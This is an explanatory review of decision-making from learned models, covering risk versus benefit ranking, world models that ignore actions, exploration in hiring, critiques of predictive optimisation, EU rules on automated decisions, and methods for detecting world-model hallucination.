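Suppose a job centre has 100 training places and 200 jobseekers. For half of them, the chance of still being out of work in a year is 80% without training and 78% with it. For the other half, it is 50% without training and 30% with it. If the centre gives the places to the people at highest risk, about two fewer people will be out of work in a year than if it trained no one, compared with about 20 fewer if it gives them to the people who would benefit most.

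Lengerich and colleagues found a real case in three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. The risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but fell again beyond 150, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. This is probably because doctors treat severe cases aggressively with water and electrolytes. Any accurate model of these records will rank severe cases as safer than moderate ones, and a hospital that followed the ranking might divert treatment from the patients it helps most. The explanation is also an inference from observational data, but it is well supported, since the recorded use of these fluids rises with sodium.

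There are some reasons to rank by risk. In the treatment example, severe patients have both the higher risk without treatment and the larger benefit (20 percentage points against five), so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the action. If 100 similar people are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' rates has about twice the standard error of a single rate for all 100, so estimating benefit as precisely as risk takes about four times as many people. Some people would also give priority to the worst-off even when others would benefit more.

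Staff may not follow a benefit ranking. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each client, based on estimated effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

### World models that stop responding to the action

A robot's world model takes the action as an input, so it might seem safe from this problem. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show why it isn't. If the recordings come from an expert who always takes the action π_E(*s*) in state *s*, then the model

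T̂(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, π_E(*s*))

fits them perfectly, where T gives the true next state. The action *a* appears on the left but has no influence on the right. Such a model predicts what happens when the expert is in charge, whatever action a planner asks about. This is what a complete lack of overlap can do.

In Push-T, a block-pushing task, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues looked for the fault in this task by holding the state fixed, swapping in nine different actions and measuring how much a model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in situations where the expert's goal left little choice of action. They acknowledge that a small change does not necessarily mean the model's prediction is wrong.

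They also set new goals for models trained on expert recordings. These goals combine familiar positions and movements in unfamiliar ways. In Avoid-T, the agent only has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must turn the block the opposite way round on the target, and in the anti-goal task it must push the block away. The table gives selected planning success rates.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
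|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | 41% | 42% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85% | 85% | 32% | 51% |
| Model given true positions | 93% | 100% | 71% | 81% |

The bottom row suggests that ignored actions do not explain all of these failures. The model there learned from the same kind of expert data, with true positions in place of images, and avoided the block without difficulty. Much of the failure on Avoid-T must therefore come from how the other models encode images. This conclusion does not extend to tasks that involve contact, because even the model with true positions did worse on them. The Sensorimotor World Model trains its codes to reveal which action occurred, as H-JEPA did on the robot-arm recordings. This was enough for Avoid-T but not for pushing the block in new ways.

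*AnyGoal* does not test a remedy, but Nam and colleagues prove that a model can handle a new combination if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the recordings cover those inputs together, and the model has learned these local rules correctly.

If the recordings contain a few examples of a rare action, one remedy is to give those examples more weight. In the hospital, only one severe patient in five went untreated, so each of those patients would count five times. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated pushing task in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When 5% of the recordings departed from the default action, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and concentrating further training on the planner's own choices cut it to 0.14. When only 0.5% departed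 from it, regret stayed above 0.7 with or without reweighting.

New trials worked better there. Adding 300 recordings of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 more from the old behaviour policy reduced it only to 0.38. The dividing line isn't sharp, because in two other tasks reweighting helped even at 0.5%.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, worked out which new data to collect. They prove that the conditional mutual information between action and next state, I(A; S′ | S), limits how much knowing the action can improve any model's predictions. It is zero wherever the action never varies. Their method, AIM, sends out a data-collecting policy with the reward

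*r* = log *q*(*a* | *s*, *s′*) − log β(*a* | *s*) + log ρ(*s*) − log *d*(*s*).

Here *q* is the probability of the action given the states before and after it, and β is how often the existing data contain that action in that state. Their difference is large when the resulting state clearly shows which action was taken and that action was rare in the existing data. The other two terms give more weight to states that are rarer in the data, *d*, than among the states the model will have to handle, ρ.

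In a simulated version of Push-T, a model trained on about 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected this way predicted the robot's own movements as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. The test used actions from a weak policy, the kind that most needs a model to practise in. The model trained on 300,000 demonstrations still did slightly better in a longer test that used a policy that pushed the block away and also scored the block's movement. Dropping either half of the reward made almost no difference to the score on the weak policy, so the experiments support gathering varied actions close to the demonstrations more strongly than they support the formula. The experiments measured predictions, and Bateman and colleagues leave use on real robots to future work.

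### Randomising and exploring

With people, the simplest way to meet both conditions is to make some of the decisions at random. A coin toss does not depend on anything about the patient, recorded or not, and it gives every action a known probability in every kind of case. If the hospital had tossed a coin for each patient, about 22.5% of the treated and 35% of the untreated would have died, and comparing those rates would have shown the treatment's true effect even if severity had not been recorded. An institution need not randomise every decision; a lender, for example, could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

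Deliberate exploration favours options whose results are uncertain, because learning about them improves later decisions. A common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas pessimism subtracts a penalty. Subtracting two standard errors made the lender's rare group of 12 borrowers look unprofitable, but adding them raises the group's estimated profit from £58 to £138 a loan and ranks it first.

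*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applied this rule to 88,666 job applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for posts in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on the application alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues built one model that selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed, and another that added a bonus for uncertainty. Both models updated their estimates as results came in.

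| Selection by | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction plus exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires, so the records held relatively few examples of their success. The predictive model selected even fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters had. The exploring model selected many more, and it still produced more hires per 100 interviews than the recruiters did, though about five fewer than the predictive model.

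Li and colleagues used archived data rather than a live experiment, so the exploring model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. To estimate how the rest would have done, they reweighted the results of interviewed applicants with similar files, which again assumes no unrecorded confounder. That assumption is more believable here than in a hospital, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was missing from the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no special insight. Being hired is still a proxy, because it depends on whether the company's interviewers liked someone and whether that person accepted the job. Li and colleagues had job performance data for only a small group.

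### Limits on experimenting with people

An unnecessary interview wastes only an afternoon, but in the hospital, assigning treatment by coin toss would leave about 50 severe patients untreated, and about ten of them would die whom treatment would have saved. Doctors who knew that could not defend the trial, and medical ethics generally permits one only when experts are unsure which option is better. But refusing to experiment can lead to more deaths if the hospital acts on the misleading model instead. Compared with the doctors' usual practice, randomising all 200 patients would cause four or five extra deaths once, while following the model would cause 17 for every 200 patients, for as long as the hospital trusted it.

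Consent is a further difficulty. Patients can decline to join a clinical trial, but defendants and welfare claimants cannot go to another court or agency. A court could not decently jail people by lottery, but it can randomise something milder, such as whether the judge sees a risk score. Where there are too few places for everyone eligible, a lottery may even be the fairest way to allocate them. Oregon used one in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

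Experiments can also be slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Detecting a fall in a death rate from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. At the invented lender's prices, Monedo's random loans in Spain would have lost about £450,000, and nearly 1,300 borrowers would have defaulted.

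Institutions sometimes randomise by accident, as when a rota assigns defendants to lenient or strict judges. Researchers can then compare outcomes without running an experiment, but they learn the effect of the judges' decisions only for defendants on whom the judges would disagree.

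## The case against optimising predictions about individual people

Some critics doubt that a prediction about someone's future is a proper basis for a decision about that person, and they would object even if an institution ran good experiments and learned how its decisions affect people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case. It defines "predictive optimisation" as the use of machine learning to predict an outcome for an individual and the use of that prediction to make a decision about them.

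College admissions illustrate the definition. Using a fitted model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admitting those with the highest predictions counts. Admitting everyone with a certain test score and an extracurricular activity doesn't, because nobody has fitted a model. A model that copies past admissions officers' decisions doesn't count either, since it forecasts nothing, and a model that ranks whole schools is excluded because it doesn't assess individual applicants.

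To find real systems, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a large machine-learning conference, and data-science contests with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 possible examples and kept eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. They describe the eight as follows.

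| System | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment |
| HireVue | Success after joining a firm | Whom to interview or hire |
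| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled, or graduating | Which students to offer help |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether someone was judged to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Whom to put in a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what rate |

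### Seven recurring flaws

Wang and colleagues checked each system for seven flaws. One is that the people at highest risk may not be those an intervention would help. A student who plans to move to another city may look like a likely dropout, but extra tutoring won't keep that student enrolled. Wang and colleagues therefore reject the umbrella argument for pure forecasting and report finding no real problem that fits it. In the hip and knee example, patients with the same risk of death may recover at different speeds and value the operation differently, and the model has no means of collecting that information from them. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if doctors use the score only to reconsider surgery for the riskiest 1% of patients. On bail, they point out that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances, but even a perfect forecast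 of who will fail to appear wouldn't lead a court to that cheaper option.

They also object to proxies, such as using re-arrests to measure crime, and to training data from a different population. New Jersey's score, the Public Safety Assessment, is used in some places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to develop it. A risk threshold based on that data leads courts there to detain too many people.

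Many social outcomes are also hard to predict. A linear model with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available. Poor accuracy can go unnoticed for years. In 2017, the health software company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, for which it claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the tool by the time independent researchers measured its AUC at 0.63.

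A fifth flaw is unequal error rates between groups, which better data can't always remove. Suppose a court flags some defendants as high-risk. Let *p* be the share of a group who would reoffend, PPV the share of flagged defendants who would, and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the court flags. The share of the other defendants whom it flags by mistake is then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

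Suppose a court flags people it predicts will reoffend in two groups of 1,000, with 400 future reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. If 60% of the flags are correct in each group and the court flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each, it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 others in the first group (27%) and 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones, but satisfied other definitions of fairness.

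People also struggle to challenge these decisions. A fault in the Allegheny tool produced wrong scores for some families, who didn't know about the fault and so couldn't ask for a correction. Wang and colleagues also cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud and the cabinet eventually resigned. Software was only part of that failure. Officials reviewed files that a risk model had flagged, and under a harsh reading of the law they often reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors.

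Finally, people adapt to what a system rewards. A proposed US scoring rule for kidney transplants would have given priority to patients whose lives a transplant would extend most. Patients whose kidneys failed at a young age would have moved up the queue, which would have given people a reason to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, or 56 pairings. They call the evidence for 34 of these partial, meaning that it comes from research on a closely related system or from their own analysis. Every entry for Velogica is partial. They attribute much of this reliance on partial evidence to vendors' secrecy. That is plausible, but secrecy is a reason to investigate a product and doesn't prove that it has the flaw. Their search also relied partly on news coverage, which tends to focus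 on systems that have caused trouble.

### From flaws to illegitimacy

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws differ from ordinary software bugs because developers can't fix them without giving up what made the product attractive. A developer can run experiments to learn what a decision does, but these may take years and may need repeating in each new place, so customers can no longer simply buy the tool and switch it on. Meaningful appeals require staff, which reduces the savings from automation. The flaws also arise from steps in every such project, such as choosing a target and collecting data, so the next project will probably have them too.

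Wang and colleagues then turn from performance to legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to exercise power over people. They assume only that a decision system must at least do what its developers promise, because the public accepted it on that basis, and they don't commit to a particular theory of legitimacy. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the flaws undermine all three. Wang and colleagues conclude that institutions should treat predictive optimisation as illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they replaced the draft's "presumptively illegitimate" with the milder "fail on its own terms".

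"Against Predictive Optimization" doesn't apply the same standard to every use of prediction. A travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday is doing predictive optimisation, but a mistake does the customer almost no harm. The standard is higher for governments than for firms, higher when people can't go elsewhere, and higher for imposing a burden than for offering an opportunity. Bail decisions need the strongest justification because the state makes them, defendants can't go elsewhere, and detention is a burden.

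The argument's weak point is that it relies on the promises made about these systems. A housing agency might promise only that its model will do slightly better than its present waiting list. The model could have all seven flaws and the agency could still keep that promise. Wang and colleagues would then need to show that the model's flaws are worse than those of the waiting list, or that the agency owes applicants something beyond better results.

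### Forests planted to match the map

*To Live in Their Utopia* (2021), by Ali Alkhatib, then at the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, starts from the power of the institution. It draws on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, which describes how governments simplify what they administer. Scott's best-known example is scientific forestry. According to VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021), European foresters used abridged maps and planted single species in grids. Yields rose at first in some places, then dropped sharply in the second generation. The maps left out the variety of species that had kept the forest productive, and the foresters had enough control over the land to remove that variety.

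A learned model also contains only what someone recorded. An institution that uses the model to make decisions rewards people who fit its categories and causes trouble for those who don't, which puts pressure on people to change. In an example quoted in reading notes on *To Live in their Utopia* (2021), Alkhatib describes designers who train models that ignore transgender identity. Such a system in effect requires trans people to shed an identity they cannot shed, while most other people never notice the requirement. An identity check, for instance, might treat a changed name or sex on someone's records as a sign of fraud. The person then has to keep explaining a mismatch that exists only because the designers assumed these facts never change.

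Officials have to simplify, because one who tried to consider everything about every applicant would never decide anything. So simplification alone can't be the objection. Alkhatib's argument is strongest where an institution can impose its categories and people can't correct them or leave. The argument also applies without machine learning. A paper form with two boxes for sex imposes the same choice, and Scott was writing about states that imposed their categories by hand.

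*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares bureaucracies and algorithms as two ways of sorting people into categories. Machine learning can use much finer categories than a filing system, so it need not discard as much information. But people can recognise an official category such as "married" and organise to change it, which is harder with a learned category that may have no name and may last only until the next update.

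The main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used race, gender and marital status. They also refused loans across whole Black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. Individual credit scores spread after the law banned these categories, and some lenders now use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Racial gaps can persist in these scores, but refused borrowers can't easily see what they have in common.

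Farrell and Fourcade are persuasive about the refused borrower, but less so about the public as a whole. Redlining lasted for decades even though its categories were visible. Narayanan points out that investigators can measure bias more easily in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. Journalists could compare COMPAS's error rates by race because each defendant had a recorded score.

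### Points systems and caseworkers

Most of the seven flaws also affect older ways of deciding. A points system for social housing uses proxies, such as an income below some threshold for need. Its points may be decades old and designed for a different population. It can rank people by need when another order would do more good, and applicants can game it more easily than a learned score because the rules are public. The arithmetic of unequal false positive rates applies to any yes-or-no judgement, by a person or a machine. The limits of prediction also apply to caseworkers, and the evidence from Meehl onwards suggests that they usually predict no better than a formula.

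The clearest difference is that people can contest a points score. An applicant who scored 48 when the threshold was 50 can add up the points again, find any mistake and show it to a tribunal. She can also campaign to change the threshold. She can do neither with a model that has 3,305 inputs, like the one for hip and knee replacements. A caseworker's true reasons may be as hard to discover as the basis for any model's prediction, but a caseworker can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit on a form. Caseworkers also differ from one another, so one officer's prejudice doesn't decide every case in the country.

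Fixing one flaw can make another worse. Wang and colleagues want people to know how a system reached its decision, but they also criticise systems that give people a reason to game them. Publishing the rule helps an honest applicant challenge an error in their record, but it also helps other applicants learn which answers to give. A public points system allows some gaming so that people can check the result.

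Wang and colleagues also cite research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. If that holds for a particular decision, an institution loses little accuracy by choosing a rule people can check, and it may have no good reason to use a complicated model.

Rules can be as rigid as any model when staff have no discretion. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who couldn't persuade her manager to remove a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned to imply that the child was a pet. This was apparently because no written rule covered a photograph and caption that were offensive only in combination. By contrast, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) describe caseworkers and triage nurses who sometimes override the official order of priority when they believe someone else would benefit more. This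 discretion allows both insight and favouritism to influence decisions.

### The procedure an algorithm would replace

In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang ask critics to compare an algorithm with the procedure an agency would otherwise use. In American social policy, that procedure is usually what Johnson and Zhang call categorical prioritisation, and seldom a caseworker's discretion. Officials pick a few attributes, sort measurements into categories and write rules that assign priority by category. The paper examines waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding.

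Rules that sort people into categories can be crude. If a programme helps families with children and an income under $20,000, a family with one child and $19,900 qualifies, while a family with four children and $20,100 gets nothing. A model could take account of exact income and the number of children. Politics also affects the choice of categories, since a well-organised group such as veterans may win priority without evidence that its members need help most. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have given too little attention to the drawbacks of these rules and to the potential of predictive algorithms to narrow inequalities. Moon and Guha (2026) likewise shift attention from the model to the principles for ranking and weighting that underlie public-sector systems.

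This is a good reply to anyone who compares an algorithm with an ideal official, but it works less well where the algorithm had no procedure to replace. Without Facebook's suicide model, there might have been no large-scale screening of users at all, so the comparison is with doing nothing. There are also alternatives besides the existing rule. Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, or spending money so that fewer eligible people go without.

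They also defend categories with the example of the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials prioritised broad groups rather than using a model to rank everyone by risk of death. They gave healthcare workers early places partly in recognition of the danger those workers had accepted. People could argue about the order and roughly predict their turn. The choice may have led to more deaths. According to a study Narayanan mentions, vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved vastly more lives, though that policy would also have rewarded risk-taking and passed over the frail.

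The two sides disagree most deeply over when an institution should settle its goals. An optimiser needs a reward function before it starts, and stating a goal at least lets people test whether a policy meets it. Johnson and Zhang treat the formal basis for priority as one of the main differences between algorithms and categories. Narayanan responds by citing *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), where the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials discover how they weigh competing values only by choosing between actual policies. If Lindblom is right, an agency that must state its objective in advance will often leave the choice to whoever builds the model. Narayanan thinks something like this has happened in organ transplants, where algorithms came to allocate organs for the greatest total benefit rather than by other ideas of who deserves one, with little public debate.

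Accuracy can't settle such choices even when everybody accepts the target. *A Baseline that Matters* compares categorical rules with a "Rashomon set", the collection of models that predict almost equally well. Two models in such a set may rank different people highest. A model's accuracy is a poor reason for refusing someone if another model, just as accurate, would have accepted her.

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. Like Johnson and Zhang, they would therefore have to look at the alternative before condemning a system, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ on who should have to prove the case. Putting that burden on the institution seems right for bail or child protection, where the institution has the data and the person can't go elsewhere, but it would also be fair to require the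 same proof for the points system already in use.

### Reasons, appeals and European law

The critics want reasons that people can understand, appeals that can change the result and, for some decisions, no automated prediction at all. European law partly meets these demands. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

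Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution can try to avoid it by adding a human signature. Narayanan describes vendors who advertise full automation and, once errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. European data protection authorities have advised that a token human role doesn't avoid Article 22. The EU Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had supplied a score to a bank, which refused a loan, and the agency argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

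In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

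An explanation of an automated decision helps people challenge wrong data more than a bad rule. A customer who learns that an old address lowered her score can correct it. If the address is right, the explanation shows what counted against her but doesn't justify counting it. The legal protection may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it.

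The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in regulating how developers build such systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to state what their data are supposed to measure and to look for gaps and biases, which addresses much of the complaint about proxies and coverage. Article 14 will require a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits and override it. Neither article requires evidence that the resulting decisions leave people better off.

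These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on fully automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act bans, including social scoring and some prediction of individual crime | In force since 2 February 2025 |
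| Data and oversight duties for credit scoring, hiring, education and law enforcement | Start on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for existing systems intended for public authorities | Compliance due by 2 August 2030 |

The ban on crime prediction covers only assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. A court tool that supports a human judgement based on facts about an actual offence could be exempt.

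Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system adversely affects them. The postponement does not mention Article 86, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is doubtful whether a refused borrower can use the right before December 2027.

Even then, a private lender's existing system will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, although an old model may need rebuilding as its borrowers change. Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement for the opposite reason, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed dealing with this.

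## Can a system detect where its own model is wrong?

Restricting decisions to what the data cover works only if the system can detect when it has gone beyond the data. MOPO lowers the reward where its networks are uncertain and MOReL ends the rollout where its networks disagree, so both need an error estimate that is high where the model is wrong. A reliable estimate lets people search widely for good decisions inside a learned model and stop where the estimated error is high, but with an unreliable one the penalty may fall on good actions and miss bad ones. Building a somewhat better model doesn't remove the problem, since *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the optimiser can choose from a large set of policies. Researchers in causal inference also worry that some of the most harmful errors produce no warning.

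### Hallucination and its warning signs

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives the most optimistic answer. It uses "hallucination" for output that looks fluent but departs from what would really happen, and argues that this is mainly a problem of training-data coverage. To test this, Hansen and Wang needed training data they controlled and simulators to check predictions against, so they assembled 65,600 recorded episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later.

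They found three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual hallucination** happens in the encoder and decoder, before the model predicts anything. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised hallucination** is a plausible future that hardly depends on the action, the fault that Nam and colleagues looked for in models of expert recordings. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the prediction error grows by less than 10%, the model is ignoring them.
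- **Scene-diverging hallucination** is an impossible event during a longer rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

They also propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. The round-trip residual is

*u*ᵣ = ‖*ẑ* − E(D(*ẑ*))‖,

where *ẑ* is the predicted code, D turns it into a picture and E encodes that picture again. A code for a scene unlike the training scenes tends to come back changed. Flow instability uses the fact that Dreamer 4 produces each frame by cleaning up noise in stages. It measures how much the estimate of the finished frame still moves between the later stages, which is little when the situation and action clearly determine the result. Inter-seed variance is the spread between predictions that start from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three numbers, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the usual amount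 of motion in the task.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's real error. The signals also detected sequences with ignored actions (AUC 0.87 to 0.89) and diverging scenes (0.92 to 0.94). The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 on diverging scenes, so the signals add almost nothing there. They add more on ignored actions, where motion scored 0.80. The number of frames recorded for a task, a crude measure of coverage, scored only 0.60 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. If hallucination is a coverage problem, it must depend on which situations the recordings contain rather than on their length.

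*MEND* (2026) also detects hallucination without labels, with an AUC of up to 0.80, and finds that a small part of each predicted frame accounts for a disproportionate share of the error.

Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip residual to choose new data. Their planner searched for action sequences on which the model would probably hallucinate, ran them in the real simulator and added the recordings to the training set. Each source in the table supplied 50 episodes per task. The scores measure how well a planner using the retrained model did on the ten unseen tasks.

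| New recordings | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Guided by the round-trip residual | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

The guided recordings gave more than half the improvement of expert or human recordings, without needing an expert. Random recordings made planning worse, although they greatly improved the model's pictures. These differences are uncertain, because each score averages only three episodes per task, or 30 in all. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view. The results seem to show that the model's errors are predictable, but not yet that they can be prevented.

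### When confidence rises with the error

Other measures of uncertainty can move the wrong way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent world models used in earlier versions of Dreamer. They trained five extra networks to predict the next code and, as is usual, treated their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Then they started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states.

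In a model that works directly from joint positions and speeds, such rollouts become unstable, and disagreement grows along with the error. In the image-based models, rollouts drifted back towards familiar codes, where the five networks had plenty of data. Their predictions therefore agreed at each step, even as the predicted body moved further from where the real one would have been. Where the familiar codes belonged to successful behaviour, the model also predicted too much reward.

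Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative, but the drift is a serious problem for a penalty based on disagreement, which would be lowest late in a rollout that had gone wrong early. This doesn't refute Hansen and Wang, who used a different architecture and checked their signals against real footage, but their sequences were only 24 frames long, so errors had less time to become hard to detect. Comparing long rollouts with actual outcomes under the same actions would expose this fault.

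Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, compared seventeen measures of uncertainty across four world models. In one test, they trained each model in a maze with a sealed room, then opened the room. Entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is, was *lower* in the new room than elsewhere for three of the four models. The room's walls looked familiar, so the predictions were sharp.

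Their own measure separates the prediction from the amount of evidence behind it:

*u* = W / (W + S),

where W is a constant and S is the total evidence the network assigns to a situation and action. With W at 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1% and evidence of 2 gives 50%. A penalty during training pushes S down, so it stays high only where recorded transitions hold it up. This measure recognised the new room in all four models, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.96. It also crossed its alarm level before each of 20 falls by a simulated agent, while entropy crossed its own before none of them. However, repainting a room without moving any walls set off the alarm too. A system that stops at every alarm would therefore give up some places where its old policy still works.

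An error range that was accurate when tested can also become unreliable when the policy changes. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) took an existing robot world model and calculated ranges that should contain the true result 90% of the time. When they gave more weight to large arm movements, as a new policy might, the ranges contained the result only 55% of the time, even though the robot and the model were the same. This matters for optimisation because, according to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), people usually measure uncertainty on data like the training data, but a controller goes wherever the model predicts it will be useful to go.

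Mittal and Gupta's remedy is to weight each test case by

*w*(*x*) = Q(*x*) / P(*x*),

the frequency of that situation and action under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one. This brought the ranges back to 91%. The experiment resampled just 192 real robot movements, and the remedy has two conditions. The old data must contain everything the new policy does, and the same action in the same recorded situation must still have the same distribution of results.

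### Measuring coverage from the data

Kim and colleagues don't rely on the model's confidence to measure coverage, because generative models can be confident far from their data. They calculate coverage from the records instead, as part of a method called CURE. Its starting point is a limit on regret:

Regret(π) ≤ ε × ‖α_π\* − α_π‖ + E[*û*(*x*, *a*\*) − *û*_π(*x*)].

Here *û* is the value the model predicts, *a*\* is the truly best action and π\* is the policy that always takes it. The model's error in comparing actions, averaged over the recorded data, is ε. The ratio α_π is how often a policy takes an action divided by how often the behaviour policy took it, and the double bars give the typical size of the difference between two of these ratios. This size multiplies ε, so model error does most damage when coverage is poor. The last term is the predicted value that the planner gives up by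 not taking *a*\*.

Nobody knows *a*\*, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with every available action *b* in turn. Their certificate is

Cert_*b* = E[*û*_π(*x*) − *û*(*x*, *b*)] − ε̂ × ‖α̂_*b* − α̂_π‖,

where the hats mark estimates. They certify the model if this stays above a small negative tolerance for every *b*.

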